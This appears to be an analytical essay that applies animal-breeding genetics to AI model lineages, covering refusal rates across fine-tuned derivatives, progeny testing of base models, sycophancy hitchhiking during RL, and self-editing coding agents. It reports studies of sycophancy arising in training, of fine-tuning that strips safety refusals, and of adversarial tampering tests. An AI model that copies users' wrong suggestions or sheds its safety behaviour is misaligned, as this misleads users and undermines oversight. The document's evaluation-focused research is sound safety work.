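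A safety scandal might lead AI developers to choose cautious base models more often, which would raise S. But they might also add so much safety training of their own that differences among the base models largely disappear.

### Selection on correlated traits

Selection on one trait can change others. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations some had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. The multivariate breeder's equation, which the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande introduced in 1979, predicts these correlated responses:

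Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in the mean of each trait. The selection gradients, β, measure how much relative reproductive success rises with each trait when the other traits stay the same. G is a matrix with each trait's additive genetic variance on the diagonal and the additive genetic covariances between traits elsewhere. For models with one parent, the total genetic variances and covariances would replace the additive ones.

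Suppose developers choose base models only for capability, and that base models with higher capability tend to have lower refusal rates:

G = [[4, −2], [−2, 4]]

β = (1, 0)

The first number in β is for capability and the second for refusal. If derivatives preserve the differences among their base models, then

Change in capability = 4 × 1 + (−2) × 0 = 4

Change in refusal = (−2) × 1 + 4 × 0 = −2

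Refusal falls by 2 points although no developer selected against it. To keep it steady, developers would also have to select for refusal, with a gradient of 0.5. Refusal would then change by −2 + 4 × 0.5 = 0 points, but capability would rise by only 4 − 2 × 0.5 = 3 points. Any average effect of the recipe adds to these changes.

An analyst who measured only refusal could wrongly predict whether it will rise or fall. Suppose differences in system prompts add 4 to the variance of each score and 3 to their covariance, because a well-written prompt improves both. The observed variances are then 8 and the observed covariance is −2 + 3 = +1. Choosing base models for measured capability now gives refusal a selection differential of +1. With a heritability of 4/8, the single-trait equation predicts that refusal will rise by half a point, but it falls by 2.

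Morrissey and colleagues estimated a slightly negative selection gradient for scrotal circumference in male Soay sheep. Yet the multivariate breeder's equation predicted an increase of 7.6 mm per generation, mostly because the trait covaries genetically with weight, which seemed to be under strong positive selection. Robertson's theorem gave an increase of 4.9 mm, with a wide margin of error.

Adding traits can make predictions worse. If the gradient for weight is wrong because food or some other unmeasured factor affects both weight and reproduction, the error spreads to the predictions for every trait genetically correlated with weight. For horn length, the multivariate equation predicted 5.5 mm, less than half the figure from either of the other methods. Morrissey and colleagues suspect that a misleading gradient for leg length caused the discrepancy.

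The missing factor may also be heritable. Heavier snow voles in the Swiss Alps survive better, and their weight is heritable, but Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues found a genetic decline in weight. In *A new explanation for unexpected evolution in body size*, Kruuk (2017) explains that genes for a larger body also lengthen development, so young voles that carry them may not finish growing before the first snow. Older juveniles weigh more when researchers catch them, which makes large size look advantageous.

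For AI models, the hidden trait might be a general readiness to follow instructions. Developers who chose base models for their coding scores could unknowingly select for it, which could lower refusal rates. There appears to be no published G for capability and refusal, so the sign and size of their covariance are unknown.

### Unequal responses and plateaus

Even under controlled conditions, selecting for higher and lower values of a trait can produce unequal responses. In *Quantitative Genomics of Aggressive Behavior in Drosophila melanogaster*, aggression in fruit flies changed more when researchers selected for it than when they selected against it. Realized heritability was about 0.1 in both directions. The less aggressive flies varied less, which made their selection differential smaller, so the unequal response is consistent with the breeder's equation.

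*Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* reports that fish selected for small size didn't respond at all, despite substantial and consistent selection. The researchers considered thirteen possible explanations and found that neither drift nor the scale of measurement could account for the result.

The longest-running example is the maize experiment that began in Illinois in 1896. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize* gives the results after about 100 generations:

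| Kernel content | Starting population | Selected for high content | Selected for low content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

Oil content rose far more than it fell in percentage points, but the proportional changes were similar, since 20% is four times the starting value of about 5% and 1% is a fifth of it. An oil content near zero, like a refusal rate near 100%, leaves little room for further change.

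The high lines kept responding for a century, while the low lines reached plateaus. According to *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*, progress stopped in the low-oil line because of measurement limits and in the low-protein line because of the plant's physiology. The low lines still had genetic variance at generation 48, when researchers reversed the direction of selection and both responded quickly.

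A ceiling on a benchmark can produce the first kind of plateau, because it hides the effect of further selection for caution.

Selection can also use up genetic variance. If a trait depends on one gene, the favored allele may soon be the only one left. The variance can last longer when a trait depends on many genes. In an example from LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, selection raises the average frequency of height-increasing alleles from 50% to 54%. Average height rises, but the variance barely changes, so selection can continue. Oil content in maize also depends on many genes. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the gap between the high-oil and low-oil lines, and none contributed more than 2%.

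New mutations can also help sustain a response to selection. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* cites an experiment in which flour beetles responded to selection on pupa weight for 130 generations and lost little genetic variance, probably because mutation replaced the variance that selection removed.

A trait can have low heritability because it has a lot of variance from other sources, even if selection hasn't used up its genetic variance. Kruuk, Clutton-Brock and colleagues found in *Heritability of fitness in a wild mammal population* that red deer traits closely tied to reproductive success were less heritable, as expected if selection had used up their genetic variance. But part of the reason was that these traits had more variance from other sources. The aggressive fruit flies also had plenty of genetic variance, and their heritability was low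 only because the environmental variance was about ten times as large.

Model lineages could run out of variance much faster than maize. Suppose developers build only on the two most cautious of five base models, and later use only descendants of the more cautious of those two. After these two rounds of selection, every model in use descends from one base model, so no differences among base models remain to select on.

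Maize plants combine alleles from different parents, which is how the high-oil line went so far beyond the starting population. Choosing among copies of models can't produce one more cautious than the most cautious model available. Further progress would depend on merging models or on new changes from recipes, which would act like mutations.

### Hitchhiking within a single training run

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, published in November 2026, measured correlated responses in language models, with a model's possible answers as the population. An answer's relative success, w, is its probability after an update divided by its probability before. If each answer keeps its trait score s, only the selection term of the Price equation remains:

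Δ = Cov(w, s)

Suppose a model repeats a user's suggestion in 40% of its answers, and an update makes each of those answers 10% more probable. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.04, so the share rises to 44%. The study calls this hitchhiking when the trait spreads because it is common among answers that earn rewards for another reason.

The sycophancy experiment from the previous section used Qwen2.5-0.5B and arithmetic questions with four options. In separate runs, the user's suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, or there was no suggestion. The researchers then tested each model on two versions of 512 new questions, with a different wrong answer suggested in each version. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the user had suggested it. The measure is 0 for a model that ignores suggestions and 1 for a model that always copies them.

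The tendency to copy suggestions ended close to 1 when the training suggestions had been right at least half the time, and near 0 in the other runs. This makes sense because copying earns more than randomly guessing among four options only when suggestions are right more than 25% of the time. In every condition, the sum of the covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change on average.

The second experiment trained Qwen3.5-2B on mathematics word problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. At the start, five were more active in correct answers, five were more active in wrong ones, and five were unrelated to correctness. The researchers trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, so the features' activity on a given answer couldn't change. The features linked to correct answers generally became more active and those linked to wrong answers less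 active, mostly within the first three to five of 20 updates.

For the ten features linked to correctness, the correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98 and the regression slope was 1.02, so the estimates were accurate in size as well as direction.

When the researchers trained all the layers, the same answer could produce different internal activity after an update, so the transmission term was no longer zero. For features linked to correct answers, the term's average size was 55% of the observed change, compared with 2% for features linked to wrong answers. Over the first three updates, selection raised one feature by about 0.10 while transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so the feature fell even though selection favored it, as the weight of the Soay sheep did.

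Despite the close agreement, the researchers describe the Price equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened, because calculating w requires the answers' probabilities after the update. Forecasting a whole training run would require further assumptions about how the model and its traits change from one update to the next. The breeder's equation makes forecasts by assuming, among other things, that the relation between parents and offspring stays the same, so its forecasts can be wrong when that relation changes.

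The researchers recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout reinforcement learning instead of testing only the finished model. In the sycophancy experiment, this would have revealed during training that the tendency to copy suggestions was growing.

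## Judging base models by their descendants

Dairy breeders relied for decades on progeny tests, which judge a parent by its offspring, because bulls give no milk.

### Bulls and their daughters

Artificial insemination lets one bull father calves in many herds, so breeders select mainly among bulls, as *Genomic selection needs to be carefully assessed to meet specific requirements* explains. However, they can observe the main traits only in the bulls' daughters. They therefore mate each young bull with a sample of cows, wait until the daughters are old enough to produce milk, and then use the best bulls widely. Japan began this testing in 1969 with 180 young Holstein bulls, according to *Development of genetic evaluation for milk production traits of Holsteins in Japan*. The daughters were milked at government stations, which were expensive and had limited room.

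Waiting for the test makes the estimate of a bull's breeding value much more accurate. *Community-based breeding programs can realize sustainable genetic gain and economic benefits* modeled several breeding programs for tropical dairy cattle. In the three conventional programs, the correlation between a bull's estimated and true breeding value was 0.33 to 0.37 before the test and 0.85 to 0.99 after it.

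The gain in accuracy follows from the intraclass correlation, t, the share of the variance that lies between families. Let V be the total variance among the derivatives of many base models. The average of n derivatives of one base model then has variance

tV + (1 − t)V/n

Only the tV belongs to the base model. The rest is luck in which derivatives the tester happened to get, and it shrinks as n grows. The reliability of the average is the base model's share:

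reliability = t / [t + (1 − t)/n] = nt / [1 + (n − 1)t]

| Derivatives tested (n) | Reliability if t = 0.2 | Reliability if t = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Reliability is the square of the correlation between the family average and the parent's true value, so a reliability of 0.56 means a correlation of 0.75. The formula assumes that the derivatives are a random sample and share only their base model.

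At the same heritability, a bull would need more offspring than a base model to be judged as reliably. A bull's daughters by different cows are half-sisters, so t is a quarter of h², whereas a base model passes on all its weights, so t can be as high as H². *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits* estimates the heritability of first-lactation milk yield in Korean Holsteins at 0.28, which makes t 0.07 for a bull's daughters. Twenty daughters then give a reliability of 0.60, and a hundred give 0.88.

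### Correcting for the herd

Daughters of a mediocre bull may give plenty of milk on a well-run farm. Suppose one bull's daughters average 9,500 kg a year in a herd where the other cows average 9,200, and a second bull's daughters average 8,800 kg where the others average 8,000. The second bull's daughters give less milk but exceed their herdmates' average by 800 kg, compared with 300 kg for the first bull's. Early Japanese evaluations compared daughters with their herdmates in this way.

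The comparison is unfair if the first herd is full of daughters of champion bulls. Best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP) deals with this by using the animal model to estimate the herd effects and all the breeding values together. Bulls with daughters in several herds link the herds. BLUP also uses the whole pedigree, as *An Appropriate Genetic Approach for Improving Reproductive Traits in Crossbred Thai–Holstein Cattle* describes, so a bull's sisters and cousins contribute to the estimate of his breeding value. Breeders can also allow for the mothers by subtracting half of each mother's breeding value from her daughter's yield, as in the German records in *The impact of genetic relationship information on genomic breeding values*.

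BLUP pulls uncertain estimates toward the mean. In the simplest case, it multiplies a family's deviation by its reliability. If five derivatives of a base model average 10 points above the mean for all families and t is 0.2, the best prediction for the next derivative is 5.6 points above the mean. If twenty derivatives had the same average, the prediction would be 8.3 points above the mean.

For public models, the recipe corresponds to the herd in animal breeding, so BLUP could correct for recipes only if developers applied the same ones to several base models.

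### Genomic selection and the shorter wait

Dairy breeders now often choose bulls before the bulls' daughters have records. Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, describe how the American program estimates the effect of each of 78,964 genetic markers from animals with records, then adds up the effects of the markers a young bull carries. Official evaluations of this kind began for Holsteins and Jerseys in January 2009, and within a few years farmers were using mostly bulls that had only genomic evaluations.

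These evaluations are less accurate than a progeny test but are available much sooner. According to *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection*, the average age of North American Holstein fathers at the birth of their offspring has fallen from six years to three. Under the breeder's equation, the gain per year is proportional to accuracy divided by this interval, so halving the interval from six years to three raises the yearly gain by about 40% even if accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.6.

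The actual gains were about this large or larger. In the United States, the average yearly improvement in net merit, an index of a cow's lifetime profit, rose from $40 in 2005–2009 to about $85 after 2010. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found that yearly genetic gain rose by 33% to 71% in three French breeds.

Genomic selection still depends on milk records. Chromosomes recombine in every generation, which gradually separates the markers from the genes they stand for, so Wiggans and Carrillo stress the need for new data. Marker effects also differ between breeds.

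The AI counterpart would be a set of quick measurements on a base model, each weighted using results from other base models whose derivatives had already been tested. The classifier that Zeng and colleagues trained on 50 variants of one small model comes close. But the American cattle database holds over 6.5 million genotypes, and no comparable collection of tested base models exists. A formula that worked for one model family might also fail for another, as marker effects do between breeds. So far the progeny test has worked better for models, since Duan found that one existing derivative usually predicted a new one better than any measurement of the base model did. The wait for derivatives is also less of a problem, because a small fine-tuning run can finish in hours.

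### A fixed panel of recipes

To run a progeny test on base models, a tester would do a crossed experiment and report the mean, spread and worst case of each base model's derivatives. The table shows invented refusal rates on harmful prompts for two base models, P and Q.

| Base model | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 | Recipe 4 | Recipe 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
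| P | 88% | 92% | 90% | 60% | 95% | 85% | 14.2 | 60% |
| Q | 80% | 82% | 78% | 79% | 81% | 80% | 1.6 | 78% |

P has the better average, and four of its five derivatives refuse more often than any derivative of Q. But Q is the safer choice for a company that doesn't know what its customers will do with the model, because recipe 4 removes much of P's caution.

Using the same recipes for every base model makes the average of each model's descendants more reliable. In the earlier crossed example, base models contributed 60 to the variance, recipes 100, and interactions and seeds 20 each. If each base model received four randomly chosen recipes, with one run of each, the reliability of its average would be 60/(60 + 140/4), or 0.63. If all the base models received the same four recipes, the recipes' average effects would cancel when base models were compared, and the reliability would be 60/(60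 + 40/4), or 0.86.

The worst result among a base model's derivatives needs more careful interpretation than the average because it depends on how many derivatives there are. Suppose their refusal rates are normally distributed with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest rate will average about 74% among five derivatives, 71% among twenty, and 67% among a hundred. A popular base model with hundreds of public derivatives will therefore tend to have a lower minimum refusal rate than an obscure one, even if the two are equally robust.

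### Spread as a trait of the parent

The variation among a base model's derivatives is a property of the base model, just as their average is. If larger tests confirmed average refusal rates of 85% for P and 80% for Q, with standard deviations of 10 and 3 points, about 6.7% of P's derivatives would refuse fewer than 70% of harmful prompts, compared with 0.04% of Q's.

Canalization, a term from the biologist Conrad Waddington, is a genotype's ability to produce the same trait despite disturbances from the environment or from changes elsewhere in the genes. *Capturing indirect genetic effects on phenotypic variability* measures environmental canalization by the variance among individuals of one genotype, with low variance meaning strong canalization. Canalization has commercial value because slaughterhouses pay less for pigs of very uneven size. Neves, Carvalheiro and Queiroz (2012) similarly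 discuss selecting beef cattle for uniformity in *Genetic and environmental heterogeneity of residual variance of weight traits*.

Both kinds of canalization have counterparts in a model. A base model is canalized against its environment if its derivatives refuse consistently under different system prompts, and against something more like mutation if they refuse consistently after training with different recipes.

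Heritability estimates for variability are low in livestock. *Genetic heterogeneity of residual variance for growth traits in American angus Cattle* reports 0.01 for weaning weight and cites values up to 0.09 for other weight traits, breeds and species. These numbers understate how much genotypes differ. As *Genetic heterogeneity of within-family variance of body weight in Atlantic salmon* explains, breeders have to infer an individual's variability from how far the individual is from its expected value. A fish from a highly variable family can easily have an average weight, so one fish's weight is weak evidence of its family's variability.

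Large families solve this problem for salmon and could do so for models, but five derivatives are too few. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from five derivatives runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. P's measured standard deviation of 14.2 points could reflect a true value from about 8.5 to 41 points. With twenty derivatives, the interval narrows to between 0.76 and 1.46 times the estimate.

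A small spread among descendants can also result from a ceiling effect, and it can be a drawback. A base model that changed little under any training recipe would be of little use to someone who wanted to teach it a new skill. The ideal parent produces descendants that vary little in refusal but responds strongly to training in a skill such as programming.

### Tests of fine-tuned models in 2025 and 2026

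Several recent papers argue that testing the base model is not enough. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that ordinary fine-tuning changes safety unpredictably. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card for each release. The card would state that safety properties don't automatically carry over to derivatives and that anyone who modifies the model must evaluate it again.

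A company that keeps its weights private can check each derivative itself. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found signs of such a check in the logs of OpenAI's fine-tuning service in June 2025. Derivatives of GPT-4o-mini made through the service were safer on average than the original, unlike those of the two open models in the study. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer check every derivative, so it would have to make and test some before release.

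OpenAI did this for its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in two high-risk fields, to see how dangerous someone else could make it. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine of them. METR had to limit its suggestions to what OpenAI could do in 14 working days, and it noted that OpenAI hadn't published the thresholds for judging the results.

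In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared 21 open-weight parent models. They applied the same nine kinds of modification, some harmless in intent, to each model and reported its worst result and an average.

Developers still rarely run such tests. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all four of their proposed evaluation practices, and most met none.

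Existing tests mostly look for the worst that a determined attacker could do. They don't estimate what will happen when an ordinary company fine-tunes the model on its own documents, which would require testing a sample of ordinary fine-tuning recipes. Running a standard safety benchmark on every derivative isn't enough either. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that the same harmless fine-tuning could seem to raise or lower safety, depending on the benchmark and the evaluator. For example, models trained to answer only "yes" or "no" can lose the ability to write coherent longer answers, which makes their scores on open-ended safety prompts hard to interpret. A progeny test should therefore also check that each derivative still works.

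### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The clearest working example of a progeny test in AI evaluates coding agents rather than base models. A coding agent is a language model plus a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025), an agent edits its own program, and the edited copy becomes its child. The language model's weights stay the same, so the lineage consists of programs.

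Two earlier methods, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), choose parent agents by their own scores on coding tasks. SICA always edits the best agent so far. DGM picks agents at random, with odds that depend on their scores and how many children they already have. Wang and colleagues argue that both methods wrongly treat a good coder as a good parent.

Their alternative takes half its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The other half refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

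CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], for all a′ in the clade of a

U(a′) is the share of coding tasks that agent a′ solves. Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to every agent's true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. They assume, among other things, that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that every edit uses the same amount of resources.

The true CMP depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the method estimates it from those that do:

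estimated CMP = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose an agent passes 4 of 10 tests and its two children pass 6 of 10 and 14 of 20. The agent's own score is 40%, but its estimated CMP is 24/40, or 60%. This estimate is an average over all three agents' tests, whereas CMP is defined in terms of the best descendant. The method narrows this gap by giving more tests to agents that do well, which increases their weight in the average.

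To choose the next parent, the method draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that its clade's results make plausible, then edits the agent with the highest draw. Clades with few results have a wide range, so the method sometimes chooses their agents. It creates agents less often than it tests them, and its rule allows about 55 agents for 800 tests.

After the searches had finished, Wang and colleagues compared each method's predictions with the highest score among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. SICA and DGM predict this score from the agent's own score, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) predicts it from the clade. The table gives the correlations on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

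| Method | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicted how good its best descendant would be. HGM's estimate was a better predictor in every comparison, but its lead varied widely. In the unweighted results, it was only slightly ahead on SWE-bench but far ahead on Polyglot.

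The correlations for HGM would mean little if the same test results entered both the prediction and the target, so Wang and colleagues excluded the agent's own results and the entire branch containing its best descendant from the prediction. The prediction therefore uses the agent's other branches, as a breeder might predict one daughter's yield from her half-sisters.

The data points are still far from independent, because an agent and its child often have the same best descendant. An agent with only one child has no results left after the exclusion, so HGM's correlations can't include such agents, while the correlations for the other methods can. The check also uses completed family trees, so it shows that branches of a family resemble one another, but not how early in a search the estimate becomes useful.

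All three methods started from the same agent in each comparison and had a budget of 800 tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, HGM's final agent solved 34 of 60, compared with 32 for DGM, 30 for SICA and 24 for the starting agent. SICA stopped producing new agents less than halfway through because of repeated errors. HGM's lead over DGM is small, but HGM used less than half as much computer time. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used, the rate rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so some of the gain carried over to new problems.

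Later systems also judge agents by their clades. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added edits based on how one agent performs across several tasks and how agents from different lineages handle the same task, and raised a Qwen-based agent's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which also replaces its evaluators as the agents improve. When they kept scores from an old evaluator, the new one barely changed the ranking, so they erased the old scores and retested the agents. A long-running progeny test for base models would face the same problem whenever its safety benchmark changed, so it would need to keep the derivatives' weights for retesting.

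The analogy with cattle is limited because a coding agent writes the edits that produce its children. A good clade score may therefore reflect skill at editing as well as good inherited code. Base models, by contrast, usually play no part in deciding how developers fine-tune them.

### Dividing the budget

Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their experiments with all three methods. A progeny test for base models includes the cost of fine-tuning as well as evaluation, so it matters how the tester divides the runs. Suppose a developer can afford 100 derivatives and wants to find one good base model among many candidates, and t is 0.2. If the base models' effects are normally distributed, the last column shows how far the winner's true value should exceed the average candidate's, in standard deviations of those effects.

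| Base models | Derivatives of each | Reliability | Expected advantage of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.71 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.56 | 1.39 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.12 |

Testing twenty base models with five derivatives each is the best of these plans for someone choosing on the average alone, although the results for each base model are fairly unreliable. A tester who cares about spread or the worst case needs more derivatives of each base model, and one with only five serious candidates should test them thoroughly.

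Evaluation can also cost more than making the candidates. Iacob and colleagues report that it accounts for almost all of the expense in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. In a paper-reviewing task, they switched the reviewing agents to a cheaper model and cut token use by a factor of 13 with little loss of performance. For base models, a tester could give every derivative a short test and reserve the long one for those near a safety threshold.

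### Which recipes, and which derivatives

The results of a progeny test, like a heritability figure, depend on the recipes used. The tester should therefore sample recipes in proportion to their actual use and report deliberate attacks separately, because an average over both would not match anyone's situation. The tester should also keep some recipes secret. Otherwise, developers could train a base model to withstand the published recipes without making it more robust in general.

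Testing existing derivatives avoids the need to fine-tune new ones, but existing derivatives are not a random sample. Han and Takahashi started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face. They filtered these by keyword, had a language model score the documentation, and chose three or four well-documented derivatives for most base models. They acknowledge that this favors publicly documented models. Three or four derivatives is also a small number for judging a parent, because at a t of 0.2, four give a reliability of only 0.5.

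Developers' habit of releasing only their better derivatives can even reverse the ranking of two parents. Suppose one base model's derivatives have an average safety score of 73 with a standard deviation of 5, and another's average 70 with a standard deviation of 10. If developers publish only the safer half of each family, the published derivatives will average 77 for the first base model and 78 for the second. The worse parent looks better because its derivatives vary more, which gives developers more high-scoring ones to publish. Selection also reduces the standard deviations to about 3 and 6.

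Developers choose which models to publish more often by capability than by safety. Selecting for capability distorts the safety scores only if capability and safety are correlated within a family. A tester can't check this from the published models alone, because the correlation among them may differ from that among all trained models. Records of unpublished runs would help, as would a rule that anyone submitting derivatives for a progeny test must include every run.

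## Whether heritability applies when changes are designed

Some genetic mutations are much more common than others, but a mutation is not more likely to occur because it would help the organism. Developers, by contrast, usually fine-tune a model to get a particular result. If most of the new variation in a lineage is intended, the statistics of inheritance may rest on a false assumption.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, explains why biologists can usually assume that offspring don't differ from their parents in any consistent direction. Cells copy DNA faithfully, each of a parent's two gene copies has an equal chance of reaching the offspring, and mutation is random with respect to function. A steady trend in a population therefore points to selection. In a model lineage, the training recipes could produce the same trend without selection.

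### Which methods need undirected change

Variance shares are calculated the same way whether the differences arose by accident or by design. The Price equation also holds in both cases, because it is only arithmetic. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* applies the equation to shared projects, which can change because people choose some versions over others or because they keep modifying versions in the same direction.

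Forecasts with the breeder's equation require the average change without selection to be either zero, as it normally is with undirected mutation, or known. In the earlier refusal example, the forecast was about 30 points too high until the calculation included the recipe's average effect.

Over several generations, the recipe can matter more than selection. Suppose developers apply the recipe from that example, which follows the line y = 5 + 0.5x, to each new generation. Without selection, the mean refusal rate would fall from 70% to 40%, then to 25%, and approach 10%. If developers always built on models that averaged 15 points above their generation's mean, the mean rate would fall to 47.5%, then to 36.3%, and approach 25%. In the long run, selection for caution would keep the rate 15 points higher than without selection, but the rate would still fall by 45 points. *Natural selection. III.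 Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this kind of balance between improvement through selection and decay in transmission.

The calculation assumes the same recipe and the same selection differential in every generation. The Price equation doesn't remove the need for those assumptions because it tracks only the mean of a trait, as *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out. Assuming a constant recipe is especially risky for AI models because developers can replace a recipe as soon as they dislike its results.

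An analyst can interpret the difference between two families of derivatives as an effect of their base models only if the recipes are independent of the base models. The recipes can still be deliberately designed.

### The same problem in human culture

Researchers who study cultural change faced this objection decades ago, because people also alter what they learn on purpose. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson included these deliberate changes in their mathematical models in the 1980s and called the process guided variation. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) explains that guided variation occurs when people modify a tradition in a consistent direction, for instance through trial and error, and others then learn the modified version. Boyd and Richerson contrasted it with a process much closer to selection, in which people compare the existing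 versions and adopt the one they prefer.

Selection requires differences to choose among, while guided variation works even if every member of a population starts out the same. If all five base models in the refusal example had refused 70% of prompts, choosing among them would not have changed the refusal rate, but the recipe would still have brought every family down to 40%. Fine-tuning is therefore much closer to guided variation than to random mutation.

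You can't tell from a trend alone which process caused it. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five in the previous generation, and measured a song's complexity by how unpredictable it was. In the first version, simpler songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but simplified the songs slightly. In the third, complex songs attracted more learners, but learners simplified them enough to outweigh that attraction. Songs became simpler in all three versions, and the graphs of declining complexity look almost identical.

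Refusal rates could fall across a public repository because developers prefer permissive base models, because fine-tuning weakens refusal, or because fine-tuning weakens it faster than a preference for cautious models can restore it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need refusal rates for parent models and their offspring, and the number of derivatives each parent has.

Experimenters can also remove selection altogether. In a transmission chain, one person hears a story and retells it to the next, so every participant has exactly one successor. According to Nettle, stories and invented languages still change in consistent directions, and the languages develop regular grammar. Vo and colleagues' chains of owl-preferring models had the same structure, so transmission must have caused the decline in the preference.

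A trait can also stay stable across generations without being copied. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people mostly reconstruct traditions instead of copying them. In Acerbi and Mesoudi's example, retellings of *Cinderella* may keep the pumpkin coach because it is memorable and each teller puts it back, even though nobody repeats the story word for word. A refusal rate that stays at 95% for several generations may also be a reconstruction, if each developer adds new safety training. Testing this would require fine-tuning the models without any safety examples. Acerbi and Mesoudi treat copying and reconstruction as two ends of a continuum, and think experiments should determine where a particular tradition falls on it.

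In *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, El Mouden, André and colleagues (2014) used the Price equation to define selection and fitness for culture. They concluded that changes other than selection matter much more in culture than in genetics, and that studying culture therefore requires different approaches. They also showed that cultural selection maximizes cultural fitness, which is distinct from genetic fitness. By the same reasoning, selection among base models would favor whatever attracts developers, which may not be what serves users.

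### Siblings and parents on Hugging Face

In the largest study of directed change in model lineages, Laufer and colleagues surveyed 1.86 million Hugging Face models. They compared models by their metadata, the structured part of a listing that gives the license, languages, task, software library and tags. They turned each model's metadata into a vector of the terms it contained, gave less weight to common terms, and calculated the cosine similarity between vectors. This part of the study covered only fine-tuned models, not merged models, adapters or quantized copies.

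Models in the same family were more alike than random pairs of models. But siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) were on average more like each other than like the parent. Five other measures gave broadly similar results, including three that used the models' documentation instead of their metadata.

Undirected mutation predicts the opposite. Suppose each derivative's score differs from its parent's by an average of d, with a standard deviation of s, and that siblings change independently. The average squared differences are then

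parent and offspring: d² + s²

two siblings: 2s²

If the changes have no direction, the average change d is zero, and siblings differ more from each other than from their parent because each has moved away from it separately. Siblings are closer to each other than to the parent only if d² is greater than s², where s is the standard deviation of the changes. For example, if a recipe lowers refusal by 30 points on average with a standard deviation of 10, a derivative typically differs from its parent by about 32 points but from its sibling by about 14.

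This pattern is compatible with high heritability, since a loss that every family shares leaves the differences among base models intact.

Laufer and colleagues also followed individual traits. Of 320,065 links between a parent and a derivative, 14.98% involved a change of license. The researchers arranged the 20 most common licenses in the order that best fitted the changes, and 84.26% of the changes went from an earlier license in that order to a later one. If changes had been equally likely in both directions, no order could have fitted much more than half of them. Licenses usually changed from restrictive or commercial ones, such as Google's Gemma license, to permissive ones, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. Laufer and colleagues say these changes often violate the terms of the original license.

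Other traits also changed in consistent directions. The listed task changed in 23% of parent-child links, and 95% of these changes were consistent with a single ordering of tasks. Derivatives listed fewer languages than their parents, increasingly only English, and had documentation about half as long.

If each derivative independently had a 15% chance of changing its license, siblings would not be more alike than parent and offspring. A derivative would have its parent's license 85% of the time. Two siblings would both keep that license 72% of the time and both change it 2% of the time, so they would agree in at most about 74% of cases. For siblings to agree more often than that, the changes must cluster in particular families. For example, if every derivative in 15% of families switched to the same new license and no others did, siblings would always agree.

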